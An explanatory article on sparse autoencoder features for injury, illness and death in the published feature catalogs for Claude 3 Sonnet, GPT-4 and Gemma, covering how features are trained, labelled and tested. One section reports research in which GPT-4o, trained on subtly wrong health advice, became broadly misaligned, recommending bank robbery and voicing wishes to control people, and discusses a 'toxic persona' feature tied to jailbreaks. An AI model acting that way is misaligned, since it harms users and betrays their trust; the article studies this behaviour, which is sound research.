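# Sparse autoencoder features for human bodies, injury, illness and death

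## How a feature is found, labelled and tested

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break a language model's internal activity into a large set of separate items, called features. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable topic, such as a bridge, a programming error or a broken bone. Anthropic and OpenAI published collections of features from their own models in 2024. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for its open Gemma models, and anyone can browse features from many models on the public website Neuronpedia. Some published features have labels about body parts, injury, disease and death. A label alone is weak evidence of what a feature does, and judging a label requires some knowledge of how it was produced.

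### Activations and neurons

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in one layer after another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the main list as a running sum, called the residual stream. The stream starts as a fixed list of numbers for the token, and each layer reads from it and adds its output to it. Components called attention heads also copy information from one token's stream into another's. The stream at the word "fracture" therefore comes to hold information from earlier in the sentence, such as that the text is about a wrist rather than a rock face. It holds nothing from later in the sentence, because these models read in one direction only.

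Researchers first looked for meaning in neurons, the units in a layer that each output a single number, but many neurons seemed to mix topics. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more topics than it has neurons by storing each topic as a direction, a particular pattern across many numbers at once. Researchers use SAEs to try to recover those directions.

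That view of neurons is now disputed. Cammarata estimates in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job, if positive and negative outputs are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. By contrast, inneratom-ai reports in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) that larger models need more neurons per token, though a smaller share of the total, to keep their predictions nearly intact. Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from decomposing whole models into parts. It is therefore unresolved whether SAE features are the model's real working parts, but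 the published catalogs still list them.

### The arithmetic of a sparse autoencoder

Let x be the list of activations at one token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, took theirs from the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model of the time. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes a strength for every feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

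Wᵢ is a list of learned weights, one for each entry of x. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, which gives a large number when x points the same way as Wᵢ. The number bᵢ shifts the result and so works as a threshold. ReLU then turns anything negative into zero. A feature with a strength above zero is active, or "fires".

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from those strengths:

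x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is the direction belonging to feature i, and c is a constant list. The rebuilt activations are thus a weighted sum of feature directions. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of the active features, each multiplied by the length of its direction, ‖dᵢ‖. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty. Without ‖dᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty without making the features any sparser, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that has no penalty and keeps only the K strongest features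 at each token.

A toy example with invented numbers shows the steps. The model has two activations per token, the dictionary has three features, and the word "fracture" in "an X-ray showed a fracture" gives x = (2, 3). For each feature, Wᵢ and dᵢ are the same list and bᵢ is −0.2. c is zero.

| Feature | Direction | Wᵢ · x + bᵢ | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| bone | (1, 0) | 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
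| injury | (0, 1) | 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 | 2.8 |
| sport | (−0.6, −0.8) | −3.6 − 0.2 = −3.8 | 0 |

The decoder adds 1.8 times the bone direction to 2.8 times the injury direction and gets (1.8, 2.8). The squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (1.8 + 2.8) = 0.46, so the loss is 0.54. Bone at 2.1, injury at 3.2 and sport at 0.5 would also give (1.8, 2.8), but the penalty would rise to 0.58 and the loss to 0.66. Training favours the description with fewer active features, which is why the sport feature stays off in a sentence with no sport in it.

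Another weakness of the toy is that it packs three directions into two numbers, which works only when few of them are active at once. If a match report had bone at 2, injury at 3 and sport at 4, the three would largely cancel to x = (−0.4, −0.2), and the encoder would return only sport, at 0.2. Real models also have this interference, but it is much smaller in a large model, which has thousands of numbers per token and can keep its directions nearly at right angles.

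At full scale, Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

### Labels, density and top output words

Training an SAE produces numbered features, and researchers add labels such as "bone" afterwards. The usual method is to collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask another language model what they have in common. Peng and colleagues describe a version that also includes texts with low activation for contrast. A language model then marks whether new texts contain the proposed concept, and researchers score the label by how well these marks agree with the feature's activations.

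A label made this way best describes a feature's strongest activations. The strongest activations of the best-known feature in Claude 3 Sonnet were essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, but weaker ones included other bridges and tourist sights. A label can also be too broad. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) asked a language model to write new texts that should activate a feature. The new texts were less likely to activate it when the model was given the automatic label along with example texts than when it was given the examples alone. They judged from samples that the labels were sometimes too general and imprecise. For example, a feature labelled "injuries" might respond only to sports injuries, or only to the word "injured".

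Catalog entries usually also give a feature's density, the share of tokens on which it is active. Density helps readers check whether a label is plausible. If a feature labelled "bone fractures" fired on one token in twenty, it would have to be firing on much more than fractures.

Top output words are the tokens that a feature's direction makes most likely to come next. Neuronpedia lists them as "positive logits". Multiplying the direction by the model's output weights gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the top output words are those with the highest scores. They can differ a lot from the words on which the feature fires. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that fired mostly on "the" in mathematical prose and made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. Similarly, a feature that fires on "broken" and raises "leg", "arm" and "wrist" may reflect which nouns usually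 follow "broken" as much as it represents injury. SAE training doesn't use the model's output, so a match between firing texts and output words is some evidence that the model uses the feature. But the calculation skips every layer between the feature and the output. This hardly matters in a one-layer model, but it makes the list only a rough guide for a feature in the middle of a deep model.

### Specificity, sensitivity and steering

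Someone who calls a feature "the injury feature" may be claiming that it is specific, meaning that the concept is present when the feature fires; that it is sensitive, meaning that the feature fires when the concept is present; or that it is causal, meaning that changing its strength changes the model's output in a way that fits the concept. Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others. Suppose a feature fires on 20 of 100 passages about fractures and on nothing else. It is perfectly specific, but its sensitivity is only 20%. Its catalog page would not reveal the 80 passages it missed, because the page shows only texts on which the feature fires.

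Specificity is the easiest to measure where a simple rule can identify the concept. Arabic script is such a case, and Bricken and colleagues found that it made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which one feature fired. The figure depended heavily on strength: 25% when the feature was barely active, 98% at high activations. Injury has no such rule, since no list of characters picks it out. For concepts of that sort Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, compare the feature's description with the text around each activation and give a score from 0 to 3:

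- 0: the feature is irrelevant throughout the context.
- 1: it is related to the context, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text.
- 2: it is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the context close by.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the text that activates it.

They scored roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features, chosen because their meanings were straightforward. Strong activations fitted the descriptions well and weak ones less so. The scores cover only texts on which the feature fired, so they can't show how often it fails to fire on text that fits its description.

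Misses, where a concept is present but its feature doesn't fire, were harder to measure. Templeton and colleagues reported "more difficulty in quantifying feature sensitivity" in a scalable and rigorous way. Test texts written to fit a description carry the writer's bias, and the feature may represent something narrower than the description. As a basic check, they ran the first sentence of the Golden Gate Bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and the bridge feature fired strongly. This is some evidence that the bridge feature is sensitive, but little evidence about features for a concept as varied as illness.

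Tian and colleagues later found a way to measure the sensitivity of many features without using labels. They gave a language model 15 texts on which a feature fired, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the feature. In a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 1 million features, 1,347 of the features they tested had a high interpretability score. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it, so the failures were not due to poor imitations. Most features with high interpretability scores therefore respond reliably to similar texts, but a minority do not. The study left out features too rare to yield 15 examples in 2 million tokens, which could easily include a feature for an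 uncommon disease.

The same study found lower average sensitivity in larger dictionaries. This is related to feature splitting, in which one broad feature in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A single San Francisco feature in Anthropic's 1-million-feature dictionary became two in the 4-million one and eleven in the 34-million one. If the broad feature survives, splitting can stop it from activating on some of the texts it should cover. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work on this effect, called absorption, in which a "math" feature does not activate on a text because a more specific "algebra" feature activates instead. An "injury" feature could fail to activate on "fracture" for the same reason, even though the model understands the injury just as well, so one inactive feature is poor evidence that a concept is absent.

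Testing whether a feature causes a change in the model's output requires an intervention. In steering, researchers force a feature to a chosen strength while the model runs and observe the output. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge. A feature for errors in computer code gave stronger evidence because it worked in both directions. Forcing it up made the model report an error in correct code, and forcing it down made the model ignore a real one. Strengths several times the maximum never occur in ordinary use, so steering is better evidence of what a feature can do than of what it normally does. Setting an active feature to zero comes closer to showing its normal effect. Attribution graphs extend the analysis to chains of features by mapping how they influence one another on a single prompt.

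Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations in which simple classifiers detected a concept chosen in advance at least as well as SAE features did, and prompting steered a model better than SAE features did. SAEs have an advantage when nobody knows beforehand which concepts to look for.

### Three questions for each case

To test whether a feature responds to a meaning or to particular words, one can vary the wording and the meaning separately. For a feature labelled as bone fractures, one test sentence could describe the injury without the word "fracture", as in "her wrist snapped", and another could use the word in a different sense, as in "a fracture in the limestone". If the feature fires on the second sentence but not the first, it is responding to the word rather than the injury, regardless of its label.

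A feature learned from text can also respond to images. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionary on text alone, but its Golden Gate Bridge feature also fired on images of the bridge. A feature for injury or illness needs to be tested separately on X-rays and on photographs of wounds.

One question about a feature is whether it concerns people in general or a particular person. In "Ben broke his leg and Anna drove him to hospital", an active injury feature indicates that an injury has come up, but it doesn't by itself show that Ben is the one injured. Keeping track of which property belongs to whom is called binding, and it matters most when the injured person may be the user.

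## Illness and harm in the catalogs of Anthropic and OpenAI

Templeton and colleagues published features from Claude 3 Sonnet on May 21, 2024, eleven weeks after Anthropic released the model. Each published feature has an ID that begins with the size of its dictionary (1M, 4M or 34M), so 1M/533737 belongs to the smallest. About 2% of features in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 12 million live features in the largest. The paper came out again as a preprint in May 2026, but its results are still about a model from early 2024.

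### The neighbourhood of an immunology feature

The paper's most detailed material on illness is a map of the features around 1M/533737, an immunology feature. To find its neighbours in the three dictionaries, Templeton and colleagues compared feature directions by cosine similarity:

cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = (dᵢ · dⱼ) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

The result is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the toy dictionary above, bone and injury score 0, so the dictionary's geometry doesn't reflect the fact that bones get injured. In Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, features on related subjects tended to have similar directions.

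A cluster near the top of the map covers people with weakened immune systems, drugs that suppress immunity and diseases that impair it. The left side runs from specific diseases, such as colds, flu and other respiratory illness, down to immune responses and then the organ systems involved in them. The right side runs from microscopic parts of the immune system, such as immunoglobulins (antibodies), down to techniques such as vaccines. A cluster at the bottom, well apart from the rest, covers immunity in legal and social settings.

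This layout is hard to explain by spelling alone. The features for "flu" and "vaccine" are close to the immunology feature, even though neither word is spelled much like "immune." Legal immunity does share the word, but its features form a separate group in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries. This is good evidence that the model distinguishes the medical and legal senses by the middle of its computation.

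It is less clear why the legal cluster is in the neighbourhood. The medical and legal senses of "immunity" share both a word and an idea, since a vaccinated child and a diplomat are both protected from something. Either could explain why the directions are close, and the map doesn't show which, or when 1M/533737 fires. Testing the feature on "the ambassador claimed immunity" and "she'd had measles as a child, so she didn't catch it again" could help separate the word from the meaning, but Templeton and colleagues report no such test.

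Legal immunity is also an easy non-medical meaning to recognize, because it is an established second sense that appears alongside words about courts, prosecutors and treaties. A loose metaphor such as "the housing market caught a cold" gives a model far fewer contextual clues. The immunology map is therefore evidence about words with two senses, but only weak evidence about figurative language in general.

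A dictionary can have features for both a word and its meaning. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, and asked it to complete "John feels". One active feature fires on the word "alone", and another fires when someone expresses a need for time to themselves, as in "I need space to think". When the researchers set each active feature to zero in turn, the feature for wanting solitude and one for sadness had the largest effects on whether the model answered "sad" rather than "happy". The feature for the word "alone" was among the most strongly active but was less useful for explaining the answer. An illness could likewise have separate features for its name and the condition, and the more strongly active one may have less effect on what the model writes next.

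A feature's label can also name a body part when the texts that activate it are about something else. Feature 34M/9493533, "brain sciences", is one of the four whose specificity the researchers scored. It fires most strongly on people recommending neuroscience books and asking what to study if they are interested in cognition, and more weakly on psychology and philosophy. Because the feature is for an academic field, there is no reason to expect it to fire on text about a concussion.

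### Harm sorted by risk

The paper's appendix has tables of about 90 more features, which the researchers selected as potentially relevant to AI safety. Claude wrote most of the descriptions. The entries closest to illness or bodily harm include these:

| Feature | Description, shortened | Heading in the tables |
|---|---|---|
| 34M/24325130 | Smallpox, a contagious and often fatal disease | Weapons of mass destruction, and catastrophic risks |
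| 34M/11862209 | Epidemics and other fast-spreading disasters | Weapons of mass destruction, and catastrophic risks |
| 34M/5454502 | Chemicals and toxic substances | Weapons of mass destruction, and catastrophic risks |
| 34M/27803518 | Violence, malice, hatred and threats | Toxicity, hate, and abuse |
| 34M/6799349 | Violence, illegality, discrimination and sexual content | Dangerous or criminal behavior |
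| 1M/954062 | Harm and abuse, including harm from drugs, credit card theft and sexual exploitation of minors | Power-seeking behavior |
| 34M/13027110 | Misinformation about Covid-19 vaccines and opposition to them | Bias and misinformation |

None of the 11 headings is for anatomy, injury or death. Most concern misuse, prejudice, deception or the dangers of AI itself. Smallpox is listed under weapons of mass destruction, next to bioterrorism and engineered viruses, although it is described only as a disease. The feature closest to death is one for ghosts, under "Representations of Self". Most of the harm in these tables is done by someone, such as a terrorist, an abuser or a thief. No entry covers a child falling off a swing or a man with heart failure.

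The headings don't reliably describe the features beneath them. For example, 1M/954062 is listed under power-seeking, but its description mentions drugs, theft and abuse and no attempt to gain power. It is also doubtful that this feature represents bodily harm, since the description includes theft.

An experiment on refusals suggests another reading, that a general harm feature may mark content to be wary of more than injury to a person. The researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet how to synthesise methamphetamine, started its reply with "I" and estimated how much each feature contributed to the next word, "cannot". The largest contribution came from a general harm feature that fires on texts about drugs, credit card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. They gave no ID for this feature, so it may or may not be 1M/954062. Credit card theft causes no bodily injury, but an assistant has reason to be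 wary of it, as it does of the other topics on that list.

The selection in the tables also reflects how the researchers searched. They could not read millions of features, so they usually wrote a prompt about a concept and checked which features fired most strongly. Sometimes they added contrasting prompts to rule out features for grammar or format. This method finds features related to the subjects of the prompts. The tables have four features on biological weapons from the largest dictionary alone, plus two on making viruses more dangerous. Prompts about burns, fractures or funerals might have turned up just as many features, but Templeton and colleagues report no such search.

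As a result, the tables don't show how the dictionaries divide up ordinary bodily harm. One broad feature might cover every injury, or there might be separate ones for cuts, broken bones and car crashes. Dying in a hospital might share a feature with dying in battle. The dictionaries may well contain features for bodily harm that the tables don't list, since the same paper's immunology map includes specific diseases and organ systems that the tables omit. Templeton and colleagues also found that concepts common in the training text nearly always had a feature, and death is a very common concept.

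Anthropic's summary for general readers has the same emphasis. Anthropic mentions immunology once, in a list of subjects whose features it says respond to both images and text. It then highlights features for misuse, bias and problematic AI behaviour. It also describes the features it found as a small subset of the concepts in the model.

The illness features also have less evidence behind them than the best-known ones. Templeton and colleagues steered the model with features for bridges, code errors, scam emails and flattery, but they report no steering with the immunology or smallpox features. The example texts came from public collections of web pages and other writing, and included none of the chats on which Anthropic fine-tunes Claude. They can therefore show that a feature fires on articles about smallpox, but not what it does when a user describes a rash.

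### GPT-4's 16 million features

OpenAI released a dictionary for GPT-4 sixteen days after Anthropic's paper. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used the method that keeps only the K strongest features at each token. The dictionary had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of the features were dead, which left about 15 million live ones, more than in an Anthropic dictionary twice the size.

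Gao and colleagues made two choices that affect what a GPT-4 feature for illness could look like. They took activations from five-sixths of the way through the model, whereas Anthropic had used the halfway point, and they fed the model text in pieces of only 64 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. If a case report names the disease in its opening lines and describes the patient's decline a page later, the piece about the decline doesn't contain the name. The short pieces make the dictionary better suited to features for local phrases than to features that track a patient through a long text.

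The dictionary also loses much of what GPT-4 computes. When Gao and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The missing part could include medical distinctions that the full model makes.

OpenAI put a viewer online that shows the documents on which a feature fires. Its announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), introduces its examples as interpretable and links to the viewer for "many other interesting features". Willison's blog post from the same day, *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, likewise describes a homepage that highlights some interesting features. Both are showcases, and the announcement does not state how the features were chosen. A search of the announcement's text finds no labels about the body, disease or violence, but the text displays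 only a few labels out of 16 million features, so this is no evidence that the viewer or the dictionary lacks such features.

One displayed feature comes near the subject by accident. Its label is "phrases relating to things (especially humans) being flawed", and its example texts include a parent's account of bad days, a religious passage about corrupt churches and a programmer's remark that every real software system has warts. The programmer uses "warts" to mean defects in a program, so the feature seems to respond to the idea of imperfection across different subjects. A next test would be a dermatologist's description of an actual wart. If the feature fired on that too, the label would need to be broader, or the feature might be responding partly to the word itself.

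OpenAI warned that many of the features had no clear pattern and that others also fired on unrelated text. It had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. An explanation can get a high score even when it is far too broad. Gao and colleagues give an example from earlier research, in which a feature fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and the explanation "fires on the word stop" scored well.

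### Wrong health advice and the features that rose

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested what happens to features when a model learns to give bad medical advice. They were studying an effect in which further training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects. They prompted GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each field, they also generated separate sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and trained a different copy of GPT-4o on each set. They trained another copy to write insecure code.

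One of the health questions is from a person who gets nosebleeds after using a sauna. The correct answer recommends drinking water, using a saline spray, avoiding frequent heat and seeing a health professional. The obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna until the body adapts. The subtly wrong answer recommends tilting the head back and taking a daily low-dose aspirin to thin the blood, but aspirin is bad advice for someone who is already bleeding.

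Training GPT-4o on wrong answers from any one of the fields made it misaligned on a test of 44 other questions, while training on correct answers did not. Wang and colleagues call a model misaligned if it shows an intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or unethical acts. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect on average than obviously wrong ones.

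To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers trained a new dictionary of 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, before its training as a chatbot. They used it in four steps:

1. They ran the 44 questions through the model before and after the bad training and computed how much each feature's average activation had changed.
2. They ranked the features by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned copies, and numbered each feature by its rank.
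3. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that could most strongly make it misaligned while its answers remained mostly coherent.
4. They labelled those ten by examining the texts on which each fired most strongly.

Several of the ten have top output words that look like material for a catalog of injuries:

| Feature | Label | Some of its top output words |
|---|---|---|
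| #10 | Toxic persona | killing, attackers, executions, assault |
| #249 | Understatement | casually, harmless, accident |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | punish, creepy, sinister |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction and narration | rehabilitation, rescued, liberated |

The texts on which #10 and #401 fire suggest different labels from the "violent death" and "recovery" that a reader might choose from the right-hand column alone. The top examples for #10 are mostly offensive or callous speech by morally dubious characters. In one, two wartime airmen joke about shooting at mansions, but another is a news report about awards for sexist remarks and involves no killing. Within a passage, the tokens where the feature fires most strongly often have no obvious connection to what is objectionable about it. Wang and colleagues describe many of the ten features as context features, which reflect something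 about a long stretch of text rather than a particular word.

The researchers had further evidence for their interpretation that #10 represents a type of character. In a collection of real chats, the feature fired most on passages that users had called offensive and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Its peak activation was higher on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a rule-breaking character than on other jailbreaks in 93% of random pairs, and higher than on ordinary harmless prompts in 96%. When they steered GPT-4o towards #10, it answered like a comically evil character and wished for control over everyone's lives. Steering away from #10 reduced misalignment in the copies that were already misaligned. Because steering had an effect in both directions, this is stronger causal evidence than Anthropic published for any of the illness or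 violence features in its tables.

Feature #10, which rose after training on bad health advice, is therefore about the speaker rather than a patient's body. The range of training data supports this reading, because #10 also rose in copies trained on bad legal advice, bad car advice and insecure code, where nobody's body is involved. An increase in a nosebleed feature could not explain that. Feature #10 doesn't represent medical error either, since steering towards it produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual mistakes.

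Feature #249, understatement, is a closer match for the sauna answers. It fires on fictional narratives that play down how serious something is, and it tended to rise in copies trained on subtly wrong answers. Telling someone with repeated nosebleeds that the problem "almost always resolves on its own" is an understatement, but so is telling a driver that flickering dashboard lights are only condensation, as one of the subtly wrong car answers does. The feature seems to track a way of speaking that is especially harmful when the subject is health.

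GPT-4o may still have features for patients and their symptoms. Ten of the 44 test questions were in a health category, including a plea for help with a hangover, so such features may well have been active. But the method selects features by how much their activation changed, so a hangover feature that fired equally strongly before and after training would not make the list. Wang and colleagues also ranked features by their change on the training examples, where #10 came only 58th. The published results don't name most of the features ranked above it, and these could include one specific to bad medicine.

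The health data also gave the clearest sign that #10 can serve as an early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health answers in different proportions. When only 5% of the answers were wrong, activation of #10 rose substantially, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% were wrong. A copy of the model that had become misaligned from insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.5% of the time after brief training on correct health advice. Activation of #10 also fell, though not to its original level. Good medical answers could partly undo the effect of bad code if both affect what kind of speaker the model imitates.

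The researchers also trained a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for inaccurate answers instead of giving it answers to copy. Unlike the other health experiments, this run on health advice collapsed, and the model neither learned to earn much reward nor became misaligned. The health findings therefore come from GPT-4o trained to copy written answers.

Later work has found similar features in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight models before and after misalignment training. Features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation rose, while features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant fell. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million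 web documents for the origin of the features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and characters who set out to do harm. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the relevant directions can be extracted before a model is made misaligned, and that a persona can be separated from a writing style.

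## Body parts and injuries in Gemma Scope

Readers can run their own sentences through Gemma, Google DeepMind's family of open models, and see which features fire. They can't do this with the features cataloged for Claude and GPT-4, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep those models' weights private. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe more than 400 SAEs they trained for Gemma 2. The SAEs have over 30 million features in total, though many probably overlap. They cover every layer of the 2B and 9B models (about 2 and 9 billion parameters) and three layers of the 27B model. The smallest SAEs have 16,384 features and the largest about 1 million.

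These SAEs handle weak activations differently from the one in the toy example. Each feature has its own learned threshold θᵢ, and any strength that doesn't exceed it becomes zero:

fᵢ(x) = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0, where zᵢ = Wᵢ · x + bᵢ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The penalty depends on the number of active features, regardless of how strongly each one activates. In the toy match report, the encoder returned only the sport feature, with an activation of 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed that feature too.

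*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers five Gemma 3 models, the largest again 27B. For the chat versions, the researchers continued training the SAEs on conversations that combined real users' prompts with Gemma's answers, so those SAEs have had some exposure to the way people describe their own problems to a chatbot. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the DeepMind team now gives basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

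Both releases are on Neuronpedia, a site that the engineer Johnny Lin created. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and other directions, including some from newer models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and use them to steer a model. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* describes each feature's page, which shows its labels, output words and density. Readers can vote on a label, add another, or type in a sentence to see whether the feature fires. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a demonstration of the newer release, focuses on safety-relevant features, much as Anthropic's tables did, so readers have to search for injury features.

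### One injury feature in full

Feature 12541 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B is a good example. Layer 20 is about halfway through the model's 42 layers. Neuronpedia lists labels from four language models:

| Labelling model | Label, shortened |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | physical injuries and medical conditions |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | physical injuries and bodily harm, particularly broken bones and wounds |
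| GPT-5 | physical injury and trauma, including harmed body parts, wounds and treatment |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | physical injuries to body parts |

All four labels include injury, but only GPT-4o-mini's covers medical conditions in general. Testing the feature on a sentence about asthma would help show whether the broader label is correct. The four models used the same labelling method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

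The top output words are "injuries" (0.74), "wounded" (0.71), "injured" (0.69) and the Spanish "herido" (0.66). The top ten also include the Spanish plural "heridos" and the French "blessés". The words that the feature makes least likely are mostly scraps of code and unrelated foreign text, and their scores, which go down to −0.52, give a rough idea of the noise. The score for "injuries" is not much larger in size, but all ten top words mean an injury or an injured person, which is very unlikely to be chance.

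The feature also raises the Spanish "herido" and the French "blessés", so its effect on the output extends beyond one family of English words. This doesn't show that the feature fires when someone describes an injury in Spanish or French. The model may also have similar output weights for "injured" and "herido" because they mean the same thing, in which case any direction that raised one would tend to raise the other. The link between languages would then come partly from the output weights and not only from the feature. A more direct test would be to enter "se rompió la pierna" ("he broke his leg"), which describes an injury without using any of the listed words, and check whether the feature fires.

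The reverse test uses injury words where there is no injury, such as "break a leg" said to an actor. If feature 12541 fired as strongly on that phrase as on a real fracture, it would be responding to the words rather than to an injury. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's announcement of the release, shows a Gemma 2 feature for figurative language that fires on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head".

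The density of 12541 is 0.172%, or about one token in 580. Neuronpedia's page lists a sample of 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, from a public text collection called the Pile. The page doesn't state that the density comes from this sample, but it probably does, because *SAEDashboard*, a tool that generates data for Neuronpedia, computes feature pages from a single supplied set of tokens. On that assumption, the feature fired on about 5,400 tokens:

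24,576 × 128 × 0.00172 ≈ 5,400

That would be one token in every four or five prompts if the activations were evenly spread, though a single accident report could account for dozens of them. The figure is plausible for the Pile, which contains many medical papers and court opinions, but it is low for this dictionary. The SAE's file name gives an average of 68 active features per token, so the average feature fires on 0.42% of tokens (68 out of 16,384), and 12541 fires less than half as often.

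### Body parts and the next word

Feature 8146 in layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B has the labels "Parts of the human body" and "external body parts" on Neuronpedia. Its top output words are "region", "muscles", "bones" and "area". These words often follow the name of an external body part, as in "shoulder region" or "thigh muscles", but don't name one themselves. The feature may well fire on "shoulder" and help the model predict the next word.

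This is to be expected in layer 24, the second-last of 26, because a language model's task is to predict the next token. A feature there can represent a body part and still make words for something else more likely. It could also represent only that a word like "region" is likely to come next, and not a body part. In that case it should fire on "coastal" as well as on "thigh", since people also write about coastal regions. The top output words alone can't rule this out.

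The labels for feature 1794, in layer 20 of the same model, conflict more clearly. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4o-mini labels it "anatomical terms related to body parts and injuries", Gemini 2.0 Flash labels it "after body parts", and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labels it "depth and height of body parts". The top output words include "injuries", "bone" and "dominance", which can all follow the name of a body part, as in "knee injuries" and "hand dominance".

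Part of the disagreement comes from the labelling methods. Both Gemini labels come from a method that, according to its Neuronpedia page, gives the labelling model the tokens with the strongest activations, the tokens that come after them, and the feature's top output words. The page also contains some of a labelling model's reasoning, which shows that the instructions allow labels about which tokens come before or after others. A model with this information is more likely to write "after body parts" than one looking for a topic. The label is still ambiguous, since it could mean that the feature fires on the word after "knee" or that it fires on "knee" and predicts what follows.

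Two sentence openings could help show whether feature 1794 responds to a topic or predicts the next word. "Injury" is a likely next word after "He retired with a chronic knee" but not after "The child sat on her knee". If the feature fired equally on both, it would be responding to the body part. If it fired only on the first, it would be either responding to the injury or predicting the next word. The feature's output words don't resolve this either, because they barely stand out from noise: "injuries" scores 0.68, and "contentLoaded", a piece of programming code, scores 0.67.

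Other features promote the names of body parts themselves. For feature 10366, in layer 12 of Gemma-2-9B, Neuronpedia lists "finger", "thumb" and "toes" among the top output words. Its three labels all describe the anatomy of the hand, but "toes" suggests that the feature covers the digits of both hands and feet.

### Other layers, wider dictionaries and Gemma 3

The features below show how much the results vary with the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. "IT" marks the chat version of a model.

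| Model and layer | Feature | Label, shortened | Some top output words | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 21 | 3247 | body parts and injuries | muscles, bones, injuries | 0.343% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 22 | 3417 | wounds and injuries | injuries, wounds, injury | 0.492% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 31 | 5783 | physical injuries and harm | injury, injuries, injured | 0.935% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, 20 | 5984 | wounds and healing | wound, wounded, herida | 0.005% |
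| Gemma-3-27B-IT, 16 | 46260 | bruise injuries | bruises, bruising | 0.002% |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT, 53 | 8905 | body parts and substances | body, Körper, cuerpo | 0.250% |

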